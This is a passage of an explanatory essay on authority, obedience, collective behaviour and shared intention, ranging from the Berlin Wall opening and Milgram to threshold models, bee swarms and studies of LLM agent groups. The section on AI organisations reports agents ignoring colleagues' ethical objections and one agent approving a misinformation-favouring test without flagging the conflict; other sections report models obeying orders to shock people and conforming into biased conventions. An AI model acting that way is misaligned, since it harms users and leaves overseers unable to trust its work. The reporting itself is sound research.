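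Schabowski had formal authority to speak for the leadership, but not to change its timetable on his own. His answer greatly influenced what followed, but he did not control what followed, because he did not know what he was setting off. Like the café owner's supplier, his listeners could hardly have known where his authority stopped.

News agencies then reported that the border was open. World History Commons notes that Reuters incorrectly reported that East Germans could use any crossing. According to DW, people in both halves of Germany had watched the press conference live. The journalists had no authority over the border, but they changed what people believed the rules were. Thousands of East Berliners went to the crossings to check, which drew still more people.

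The guards' own chain of command had told them nothing about new rules. Harald Jäger, the senior officer of the Stasi (the secret police) at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, had no orders on how to handle the crowds, according to the historian Mary Elise Sarotte. He telephoned his superiors repeatedly but never got an instruction that dealt with the situation. They had the formal authority to open the gate or to order force, and they did neither. For a while the officers let a few people out and, without telling them, stripped them of their citizenship by stamping their passports invalid, but the crowd kept growing.

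In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The superiors of Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin Wall crossing, didn't even do that. They kept the right to decide but left him to make the decision. Near 11 p.m., with some 20,000 people demanding that he open the gate, he kept shouting at his guards: "What shall I do? Order you to shoot?" (quoted in Time's *Nov. 9, 1989*). He raised the barrier at 11:30.

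Jäger had real authority at that moment. He could open the gate, hold out a little longer or try to order his men to fire, and the guards would have had to accept whichever order he gave. But he couldn't make the crowd go home, so he controlled little beyond the gate. In Barnard's view, the old travel rules had lost their authority an hour or more earlier, when the people in front of the barrier stopped accepting them.

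The barriers at six other crossings went up around midnight, according to East Side Gallery's *And what makes me especially happy is that the Wall opened*. If they would have gone up even if Jäger had kept his closed, his choice had little influence on whether the border opened that night, though it had a lot on whether anyone died at his crossing. He takes much the same view in The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014), where he says that the citizens who gathered opened the Wall and that he can take credit only for the lack of bloodshed. He may be too modest, since the other crossings opened after his and perhaps because of it. He had not wanted the border to open, and The Independent reports that he wept that night from humiliation and defeat.

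### Why people follow orders they dislike

Jäger spent years enforcing a border before he opened it. At Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would go under orders. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give another man a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know this. In the baseline experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest shock.

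The experimenter could not punish anyone, and the volunteers could keep their payment if they stopped. His authority therefore depended almost entirely on their accepting it, as Barnard would have expected, but his position mattered too. In another version, the experimenter left the room and someone who appeared to be a fellow volunteer suggested the increases. Only 4 of 20 volunteers went to the end in that version, and none did when two experimenters gave contradictory orders.

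Milgram explained obedience by what he called the "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and feel responsible to the authority but not for the result. The term uses "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. People in this state feel less like agents in List's sense, even though they still understand the situation and can stop.

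The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think instead that participants carried on because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile. They point to the set phrases the experimenter used when someone hesitated. The bluntest order, that the participant had no other choice, worked worst. In a later partial replication by Jerry Burger, nobody who heard it carried on. If people had simply handed over their will, a direct order should have worked best.

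That evidence has a weakness, because the experimenter used the bluntest phrase only on people who had already resisted the milder ones. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues therefore gave different participants different kinds of prompt in a separate online experiment. Appeals to the needs of the research again kept people going better than orders did. However, the task was only to pick unpleasant words for increasingly pleasant groups of people, which is very different from hurting a screaming man.

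Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) measured how acting under orders affects the sense of agency. Volunteers in pairs took turns in a role where they could press a key to give their partner a real, mildly painful shock in return for a little money. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the person who had pressed the key estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they act voluntarily, so researchers use the estimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. When following orders, the volunteers judged the delay as longer and their brains responded less strongly to the tone than when they chose freely.

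This fits Milgram's idea that people under orders feel that their actions are less their own. It doesn't refute Haslam and Reicher, because someone can feel less in charge of an action and still believe in its purpose. The measure also covers only how people experience an action. Caspar's volunteers pressed the same key with the same finger in both conditions, and they could have refused.

### AI agents under orders

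Researchers have also run Milgram's experiment on language models. *PAVE* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which GPT-3 and GPT-4, playing human participants, gave a stranger increasingly strong shocks when instructed to. The models' training data very likely included accounts of the famous experiment, so they may have been reproducing those accounts.

Newer experiments vary the rank of whoever gives the instruction. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a test of eight models in which the source of a norm ranged from an executive mandate to a casual remark by a few people. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% and did not rise with the strength of the authority, although individual models differed a great deal. Authority can add little to an instruction that the agents would have followed anyway. Similarly, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites experiments by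 Anthropic in which a prompt that set up a hierarchy changed little.

Rank can still affect the work. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of five AI agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a hierarchical team and one from a flat team. The teams had the same models in the same roles and differed only in the manager's authority. The manager could force another agent to revise up to twice per report in the hierarchical team, but could only comment in the flat team.

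A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful than the hierarchical teams' reports, at 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5. The hierarchical teams also used about 50% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The first drafts in the two kinds of team were indistinguishable. When ordered to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of its draft and added words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues interpret this as complying without reconsidering, though some of the hedging may have been genuine caution. Two human judges who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed with each other, so readers might not notice the difference.

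A manager that can't check a claim is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who does best to approve. These managers nevertheless sent work back in 32 of 43 runs. The laptops' specifications, the one thing anyone could easily check, were almost always right in both kinds of team, so managers had little to correct there. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a failed check should trigger a revision, rather than a manager's opinion alone.

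### A colony that invented its own offices

In 2026 Y Combinator Labs and a start-up called Olam Labs put 50 AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into the video game Minecraft and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The researchers appointed no leader, but an agent called Ada soon became one. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada, which was at the top of the directory. Ada received 616 direct messages in three hours. It drew up a settlement plan, and other agents began to ask its permission before acting, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*.

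Ada had no formal authority at first. It held its position because of an alphabetical accident and because the other agents were willing to treat it as a boss. This is close to a pure case of Barnard's theory. The colony soon developed Weber's kind of authority too, creating offices with defined duties. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes four agents spending 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to look after one piece of bone meal for one wheat plant. After one agent ate a roast chicken that Ada had thrown to another, the colony banned throwing food and required rations to go into labelled chests.

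The colony never thrived. Monsters killed 22 agents on the first night, and Ada later told the others to stay in lit shelters until they had a safe task. Death was only a minor setback, since a dead agent lost its equipment but came straight back, whereas waiting in shelters made it harder to gather food. Ada had real authority and used it to protect the colony from a minor danger in a way that hindered its goal.

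Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much better at a different task in the same game. They also started without assigned roles, but they soon divided the work and killed the final dragon after about 27 hours, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. They died 605 times but kept playing. They sent 229 messages, or roughly 2 per agent per hour, compared with about 39 in the 50-agent colony.

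The difference may not be due to hierarchy, because the groups also differed in size, model, time and goal. Killing a dragon is a much clearer goal than building a civilisation. The colony's researchers also ran it only once. *PAVE* mentions other simulations in which groups of AI agents with elected leaders lasted longer and fared better than leaderless groups.

### Organisations of AI agents and single agents

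The colony had no single agent to compare it with, but *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. Most of the team work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its model Claude Opus 4.1, both as a single agent and as a whole organisation. In ten tasks the model acted as a consultancy advising clients on problems that had led real companies into trouble with US regulators, such as how to raise a regional bank's profits. In two others it wrote software, such as a system for recommending news articles when false ones attracted more views.

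The organisations did better than the single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, Shen and colleagues measured ethics by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude, on a scale from 1 to 7. The single agent scored 2.92 points higher, partly because it refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that answered the client. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations also scored the organisations lower, at 0.38 out of 1 against 0.72.

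Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the organisations divided the work. A manager split the task, and each agent thought about its own piece. An agent that prepared financial projections had no reason to ask whether the plan was legal, whereas a single agent was given the whole problem. Some agents in the consultancy objected, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. The objectors lost their influence without being overruled, because the others could finish the proposal without them.

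Formal authority to stop bad work didn't help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a test that favoured misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced system and had the power to reject the test, but approved it without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can make everyone less careful, because each agent assumes ethics is someone else's job.

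Rank seems to have mattered little. Across 90 randomly generated consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, hierarchical ones did only slightly worse than others on both business and ethics. The choice of model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two OpenAI models showed no general gap. In the news task, though, Opus 4.5 improved the single agent and the organisation by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14, and a developer who tested only the single agent would have missed it.

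## Swarm dynamics: collective behaviour without a commander

Suppose the clerk's alert never goes out. A family at the edge of the district smells smoke and drives away. Their neighbours see them go and start packing, the people opposite notice two empty driveways and leave too, and by midnight the street is deserted. Most of those who left never saw a fire, and nobody told them to go. On another night, the same family could leave and the neighbours could stay home.

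The family didn't appoint a delegate and had no authority over the other households on the street. The difference between the first night and the second came from how those households reacted to one another.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic account of such cases in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins in. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 potential rioters, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

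Suppose the person with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, and everyone else stays the same. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, yet Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lunatic.

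Let F(x) be the number of people in a crowd whose threshold is x or lower. When x people are rioting, F(x) people are willing to riot, so the riot grows as long as F(x) is greater than x and stops when the two are equal. The riot stops at 100 people in the first crowd and at 1 in the second.

The person who breaks the first window does the same thing in both crowds. His influence over whether everybody riots is 1 in the first crowd and 0 in the second, and he has no control in either, since he can't choose how far the riot goes or call it off. Other people in the first crowd also made a difference. If the person with threshold 1 had stayed at home, only one person would have rioted, and without the person with threshold 50, only 50 would have. If we add up how many fewer people would have rioted without each person, we get 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050, though only 100 people rioted. We can therefore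 infer very little about the instigator from the size of the outcome.

The outcome is also a poor guide to the crowd's average mood. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds spread) is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins. The slightly wider spread adds a few people with very low thresholds, who are enough to bring in the rest.

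The model's weak point is that thresholds are hard to observe. If we infer them from who joined a riot, we can't then use them to explain who joined. People also react differently to friends and strangers, as Granovetter recognised, so two crowds with the same thresholds can behave differently depending on who can see whom. The economist Timur Kuran used the difficulty of observing thresholds to help explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even those who took part. People under those governments hid what they thought, so nobody could see how little it would take to bring a crowd out.

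### Information cascades

Granovetter's model doesn't explain why people wait for others to act. One reason is that others may know something they don't. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people who learn from what others do can end up ignoring their own evidence.

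Say the district has two roads out, north and south, and the fire has blocked one of them. Each is equally likely to be the safe one. Every driver has a private hint, such as a glimpse of smoke, that is right 70% of the time. The drivers reach the junction one by one and can see which way the earlier ones turned, but not what hints they had.

The first driver follows her hint. If the second driver has the same hint, he goes the same way. If he has the opposite one, the evidence is tied and he tosses a coin. Suppose both go north, but the third driver's hint points south. She has to decide whether to trust her hint or follow the other two.

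She should go north, even though her own hint favours south. The first turn favours north by 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. The second is weaker evidence, because it may have been decided by a coin toss. The second driver would go north with probability 0.85 if north were safe (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it were not (0.3 plus half of 0.7), so this turn favours north by 1.31 to 1. Together the two turns favour north by about 3.05 to 1, which outweighs her own hint's 2.33 to 1 for south. She would also have gone north with the other hint.

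The fourth driver learns nothing from the third driver's turn, because she would have gone north either way. The result is an information cascade, in which he and every driver behind him face the same choice she did, with no more information than she had.

| First two drivers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both take the safe road, and everyone follows | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 |
| Both take the blocked road, and everyone follows | 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 |
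| They split, the evidence cancels out, and the next pair starts afresh | 0.21 |

About 25% of the cascades that form (0.195/0.79) lead to the fire. A driver with nobody to copy would go wrong 30% of the time, so the queue does only a little better than one person. If 21 drivers had stopped to compare hints and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time, because the vote would have used hints that their choices in the queue did not reveal.

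The first driver has a large influence on where the queue goes. If north is safe, the queue ends up going north with probability 0.96 when she turns north and 0.26 when she turns south, a difference of 0.70. She has this influence because she arrived first, not because she knows more than the others. Once a cascade has begun, an ordinary driver has no influence on those behind.

Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. A fire officer whose hints are right 90% of the time would follow her own, since odds of 9 to 1 outweigh 3 to 1, and drivers who recognised her uniform would have reason to reconsider. In the 1990s, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt found that people do fall into cascades in laboratory versions of this game. But the economist Georg Weizsäcker later pooled the data from many such experiments and found that people often stick to their own hint when they would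 do better to follow the others. This helps those behind them, who can learn something from their choices.

### Traces in the environment

The drivers have to see one another, but ants can coordinate without meeting. An ant that has found food leaves a trail of a chemical called pheromone on her way home. Other ants prefer the stronger trails and add to them. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination, in which animals respond to changes that others have made to their surroundings.

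In the 1980s Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a long and a short bridge to the same food. The ants chose at random at first, but those on the short bridge came back sooner, so pheromone built up faster there. Most ants soon used the short bridge, though none had compared the two. When the researchers offered only the long bridge and added the short one half an hour later, the ants mostly kept to the long one. Like the queue of cars, the colony had settled on a choice too early for new evidence to change it much.

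*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* points out that stigmergy can explain cooperation among agents with no foresight or rationality. It also suggests that, as a network of traces becomes more reliable, each individual changes it less and is guided by it more, until it is simpler to think of the medium as directing the agents. An ant that joins a busy trail late does have almost no influence on it. But a trail has no goals, so it isn't an agent on List's definition, and saying that it directs the ants is a figure of speech.

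Language-model agents can coordinate in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as their equivalents of the pheromone trail. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents no memory between turns and a shared store of text that steadily decayed, so the agents had to keep rewriting text to preserve it. The agents could also send messages, so they did not rely only on the store to coordinate. Across repeated runs with different models, they divided up roles, set rules for managing the store and developed increasingly elaborate myths. Nobody had asked them to do any of this, though their training data presumably included many myths.

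Someone outside a swarm can control it even if it has no commander. Engineers at Harvard built ant-inspired robots whose two main settings are how strongly they follow a signal and whether they deposit or remove material. Harvard SEAS reports that the engineers could switch the swarm from building a structure to taking one apart by changing these settings. They chose the kind of result without telling any robot where to go. Two settings give them far too little variety to dictate every detail, as Ashby's law would suggest.

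### How honeybees choose a home

When a honeybee colony outgrows its nest, a swarm of about 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new cavity. In *Honeybee Democracy* (2010), the biologist Thomas Seeley described how they choose one. A scout that finds a promising hole returns and performs a waggle dance that indicates the hole's direction and distance. The better the site, the more times she repeats the dance. Other scouts follow the dance, fly out and inspect the hole. A scout dances less after each trip and eventually stops, so a site that attracts few new supporters eventually has no scouts dancing for it.

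Once a quorum of roughly 20 to 30 scouts is at one site at the same time, they begin signalling to the rest of the swarm to warm up for flight, even if not all the scouts agree. A higher quorum makes mistakes less likely but takes longer to reach, while the bees hang in the open using up their food. The queen takes no part in the decision. On an island off Maine, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered each of five swarms one roomy box and four cramped ones, and four of the swarms moved towards the roomy one.

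Scouts copy one another as the drivers do, but they end up in the wrong place less often, mainly because a dance persuades a scout only to look at a site. She judges the site for herself before she dances for it, so every new supporter adds evidence. In simulations by Christian List, Christian Elsholtz and Seeley, swarms chose reliably when bees relied on one another to decide where to look but judged quality independently. The swarms did much worse when bees also copied one another's judgements.

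One drawback of a quorum is that it ends the search. The usual robot versions discard rejected sites, which is a problem if the chosen shelter later deteriorates. Khurana and Sofge therefore propose a model in which robots keep every site in memory and can return to the next best.

A few members who know where they want to go can lead a group. In 2005 Iain Couzin and colleagues simulated animals that kept their distance from close neighbours and otherwise moved towards and alongside those nearby. A few also had a preferred direction, which they balanced against staying with the group. The others could not tell who these few were, but the group went their way, and larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members. In later experiments with walking crowds of 200 people, ten informed people led most of the crowd to a target without speaking or gesturing.

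These leaders come closer to controlling the group than Granovetter's window-breaker because they can choose its direction and keep correcting its course, but they lead only as long as the rest have no strong preference. Couzin's group later trained fish to prefer one of two targets. A minority with a stronger preference could win against a larger group with a weaker one, but when the researchers added untrained fish with no particular preference, the larger group usually prevailed.

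### Is the colony an agent?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a superorganism is among the questions swarm researchers study, and cites David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober's 1989 work on it. Wilson and Sober argued that a group can be an organism, much as an animal is, if natural selection has acted on the group as a unit and shaped its members to serve it. A honeybee colony is a good candidate, because workers seldom reproduce and depend on the colony's survival to pass on their genes.

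Not every organism is an agent, so the swarm still has to meet List's three conditions for agency. The number of scouts dancing for each site tracks the site's quality, which looks like a representation. The swarm reliably settles in roomy, sheltered cavities, which looks like a goal, and it acts when it flies there. Most scouts visit only one site, so the comparison between sites takes place in the swarm as a whole rather than in any one bee.

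The swarm may be an agent, and not just behave like one, even if a description of what each scout does explains everything without mentioning the swarm's "beliefs". A description of what each nerve cell does might account for everything a cat does, and we don't conclude that the cat has no goals. Attributing goals to the swarm also helps us predict what it will do, as List's test requires. To predict which of five unfamiliar boxes a swarm will pick, it is much easier to ask which box makes the best nest than to follow hundreds of dances.

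By that test, the swarm is an agent in List's minimal sense, but its agency covers little more than finding a home, so it resembles the robot vacuum cleaner more than the clerk. The rioting crowd and the queue of cars don't qualify. The queue picks the safe road three times out of four, but if the road ahead were burning, it would turn round only because individual drivers saw the flames. A good outcome is therefore poor evidence of agency, and a group correcting itself when circumstances change is better evidence. Some researchers hope to settle such cases by measuring whether the whole carries information that its parts lack, but a group might carry such information without wanting anything.

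### Conventions among language models

A group can settle on a convention without anyone having to choose it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would form one. They had 24 copies of the same model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five games and was not told that it belonged to a population.

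The agents nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took at most 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, and somewhat longer with the older Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

All the letters were equally good, but the groups favoured some over others, even when individual agents did not. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents react to their memories. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 51% of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. A test of a single agent in its first game would therefore have found no bias. But after an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it next played M 85% of the time. After it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it next played Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, agents leaned towards M overall. They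 then met M more often, matched on it more often and stuck with it.

The researchers then let a group settle on one letter and added agents that always played the other. Similar experiments with people had found that about 25% of the group had to be committed in this way to overturn a convention. Among the models, the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% came from a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, so a single committed agent could bring everyone over. As with the riot, its influence depended on the others, who were already inclined to drop the convention. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter even without committed agents.

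### Larger groups and collective bias

Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the game with socially loaded pairs of words and groups of different sizes, using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026). In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that the agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. With the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models started out nearly the same, but groups of Phi and QwQ agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

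Group size changed the results because chance mattered less in larger groups. In a small group, a word that happens to get ahead in the first few games can spread to everyone. In a large one, early accidents cancel out, and whichever word the agents' reactions favour even slightly wins every time. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the groups grew. Some pairs became completely predictable with two agents, and others only with about 10,000. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", as did groups of fewer than six, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", a reversal that a developer would have missed by testing groups of four.

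Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then used these records to simulate large groups instead of running 10,000 live models. The largest simulated group had a million agents, according to a university press release by Shamim Quadir. The simulations closely matched live runs where the researchers compared them. Quadir also reports the researchers' caution that by "misalignment" they mean a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

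### Majority force

In the naming game, each agent learns from one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed each agent everyone's current opinion. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw the full list and chose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

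Let m be the majority's lead, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents hold option A and 20 hold B, m is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly every model's probability of choosing A follows the same curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. With β = 0.5, an agent that sees the 30–20 split picks A 55% of the time. If everyone chose at that rate, the lead would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.1 and soon disappear. With β = 2, the agent picks A 69% of the time, and the lead would grow to 0.38. A small lead can grow only when β is above 1. The same equation describes how the atoms in a magnet line up.

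For complete agreement, β has to be higher still, at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed in none. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could reach agreement.

| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
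|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group and suggest that more capable models can hold larger groups together. The comparison is weak because people keep groups together through friendships and shared history, while these agents only read a list.

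The limit may come from how the agents read that list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents recognise a strong majority at any group size but get worse at recognising a narrow one as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had found no such decline when they asked the models to count, so the two explanations conflict. One could test them by giving each agent the totals instead of the list. If reading is the problem, the limit should then largely disappear.

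Newer models don't seem to show the same decline. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 and found that β stayed level or rose slightly. Larger groups were at least as likely as smaller ones to reach a bad result through conformity. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that such a group can keep that result even after the conditions that caused it have gone.

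All of these models are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and GPT-5 mini, the newest, from August 2025. The exact limits and percentages are therefore of little use for predicting how current systems will behave. The mechanisms are more likely to last, because they need only agents that respond to one another, but their strength has to be measured again for each model. The tasks are also extremely simple. An agent choosing between two meaningless letters has no reason to resist the majority, whereas one that can check an answer may have a reason. De Marzo said that his results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex work.

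There is less evidence from richer tasks with current models. The team that ran the 50-agent Minecraft colony also had OpenAI's agents play Anthropic's in the strategy game Mindustry, and OpenAI's agents won six of the seven games. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers thought the winners behaved more like a hive, while the losers had a single leader and something like democratic decisions. The results can't show that hive-like behaviour caused the wins, because there were only seven games and the two sides used different models.

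### SwarmWorld

Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler at MIT gave language-model agents a harder task in a simulated world called SwarmWorld. Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo, không cần giao tiếp* describes the world as a grid of 72 by 54 squares with raw materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed, and regular storms, droughts and pollution. The researchers told 200 identical agents to develop materials and devices to help the world withstand these disasters, and gave none of them a role.

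They compared four arrangements. In the first, agents could talk, teach, trade and edit one another's devices. The second banned all communication but let agents inspect and copy what others had built. The third also stopped them from inheriting code or seeing who had made what, so they noticed only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply. The fourth put each of 100 agents in its own world and took the best result on each measure.

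Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) reports that most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device, not in conversation. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another found it, copied the program, raised the setting to 0.50 and put the changed program into its own device to compare the two. This copying worked much like a pheromone trail, except that a machine carries far more information than a scent. Some agents took to exploring, while others stayed near the machines to build and repair them.

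The researchers then removed all the agents and let the disasters come. Even in the third arrangement, the shared world scored 0.0446 for keeping its services running, about 25% more than the separate worlds' 0.0356. The comparison was fairly demanding, because the separate worlds were represented by their best performer on each measure. The separate worlds also remained competitive at producing the single best device. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which mattered for building and maintaining a whole set of technologies rather than for setting one record.

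Unlike the agents in the naming game, these agents shared a goal from the start, because the researchers had given it to them. Each agent could intend to make the world more resilient and could understand what a particular machine was for. But in the worlds without communication, the agents had no way to agree on a plan or divide up the work, and none of them had designed the overall set of machines that was in place when the storms came.

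## Acting together: shared intentions and team reasoning

People can want the same thing, and even bring it about between them, without acting together. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this with two scenes in a park. In one, people are scattered over the grass when it starts to rain, and each runs to the only shelter. In the other, the same people make the same movements, but as dancers whose choreographer has told them to meet there. Only the dancers are acting together. Since the movements are the same in both scenes, Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend.

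Some cases are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes people who cause severe environmental damage as a side effect of their separate projects. None of them intends the damage or does enough to cause it alone. Some philosophers think the polluters still damaged the environment jointly, while others think their acts merely added up, like those of the people running from the rain.

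### The business-school graduates

In 1988 Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to define acting together using only ordinary intentions and beliefs. Roughly, a member of a group takes part in a joint action if she intends to do her share, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that they all believe this of one another.

Searle replied with an example about business school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate intends to help humanity by being selfish, expects the others to do the same, and knows that they expect it too. They meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they are not acting together. If they instead make a pact on their last day to help humanity by each being selfish, they go on to do exactly what they would have done without it, but now they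 are acting together. A good account of shared agency has to explain the difference between these two cases.

According to Searle, the pact gives each graduate a we-intention. He rejected the idea of a group mind, so a we-intention is a state of one person's mind, but we can't break it down into an ordinary intention plus beliefs about other people. When two cooks make a hollandaise sauce, the one who stirs intends something like "we are making the sauce by means of my stirring". She could intend this even if she were hallucinating the other cook. Similarly, a graduate who has made the pact intends that "we" help humanity by means of her own selfish career, whereas a graduate without a pact intends only that she help humanity.

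This account is right about both versions of the story, but it explains little. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, describes a case in which you are pushing a car and someone comes to help. You now believe that he is helping and you accept it, but your intention seems unlikely to have changed into a different kind. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, object that Searle relies on the ideas of cooperation and a collective goal without analysing either.

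Searle can reply that some idea has to be basic. If we say that each graduate intends to do her part in a shared activity, we have already used the notion we wanted to explain. But we-intentions aren't enough for people to act together intentionally, as an example from Ludwig shows. Three inmates, each in a different, distant institution, dream that an angel has ordered them to help partners they will never know blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. They escape, and by coincidence they plant their explosives on the same day and destroy the bridge. Each seems to have a we-intention, but they didn't intentionally destroy the bridge together, because nothing connected them. Searle says little about what kind of connection is needed.

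### Interlocking plans

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) describes this connection in terms of the ordinary intentions people have when they plan alone. He imagines two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at about the same speed. All three keep out of one another's way and can see what the others are doing, but the stranger isn't walking with the other two.

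On Bratman's account, each of the two companions intends that they both walk, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. A gangster who bundles someone into a car may intend that "we are going for a ride", but he doesn't care whether his passenger intends it. The companions also intend their detailed plans to fit together. If two people want to go to New York together, but one secretly plans to trick the other, who wants to drive, into taking the train, they don't fully share an intention. Each companion also adjusts to what the other does along the way, would give the other at least a little help if needed, and would drop the plan if the other did. Finally, all of this is common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

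Bratman restricts the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so suppose the class has only two graduates. Without a pact, each expects the other to be selfish but doesn't intend it. If one decided to enter a monastery, the other would have no reason to talk him out of it unless they had made a pact, in which case his career would be part of what she intended.

The pact doesn't fit Bratman's account perfectly, because once the two have left the room, they can pursue their careers without ever adjusting to each other. Gold and Sugden explain that Bratman calls this "pre-packaged cooperation". Making the plan may have been a shared activity in his full sense, but carrying it out is not. So Bratman can explain what the pact changed, but he has to treat the careers that follow as a weaker case of acting together than the walk.

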